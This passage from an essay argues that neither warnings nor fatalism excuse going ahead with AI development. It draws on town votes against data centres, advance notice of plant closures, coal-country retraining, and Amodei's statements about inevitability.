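Each town also faced its own version of the replaceability argument. If it refused, the company might build in the next county, and the town would lose the tax revenue while AI developed just as fast. That is a fair point about one town, but refusals by forty towns make land and electricity harder to find, and a few state governments could do far more. Voters in those 40 places were able to refuse, and Mahoney connects their votes to an older demand by Black environmental activists for a meaningful say in whether polluting facilities are built in their communities at all.

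### Warnings, preparation and fatalism

Developers who say that advanced AI is coming may be telling people what they believe. If Amodei expects AI to displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years, he would be wrong to keep quiet. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", the company answered that it had always been "transparent" about both benefits and risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Such openness is valuable, but warning people doesn't give a company permission to go ahead. Large American employers generally have to give workers 60 days' notice before closing a plant, and workers who receive that notice haven't thereby agreed to the closure.

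Denying a likely change can do harm. In 2017 Reuters reported that retraining courses in the coal country of south-western Pennsylvania were struggling to fill places because many miners believed President Trump would bring coal jobs back. The industry employed about 50,000 Americans then and has since shrunk. A union that tells translators or programmers that AI will never do their work could leave them just as unprepared, and might neglect to bargain over severance pay while employers still need them.

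People can prepare for a change without believing it is inevitable. Suppose a course costs a worker $5,000 and would save her $40,000 if her job disappears. The course is worth taking if her chance of losing the job is above 12.5% (5,000 ÷ 40,000). A union can recommend the course and campaign against the job cuts at the same time. Telling her that the cuts are certain would give her little extra reason to take the course, but could take away her reason to join the campaign.

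Some people who don't sell AI are also fatalistic about it. Westervelt is angriest with those who know a crisis is real but don't believe people can do anything about it, and she compares moderates who accept AI with moderates who accept climate change. She argues that they must expect to be spared. Some comfortable people may expect that, but those who think AI will kill everyone can't.

In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A few paragraphs earlier, he describes humanity's passage through powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". The two statements are consistent if AI is certain to arrive and its outcome is still open. But if belief in doom can be self-fulfilling, so can the belief that nobody can stop AI.

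Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimists too, but they still campaign for a halt. A pessimist who has given up on prevention might instead accept a well-paid job at an AI company, reasoning that everyone will die whether or not she takes it. Her excuse is no better than the optimist's, because each of the three poisoners could have given the same one.
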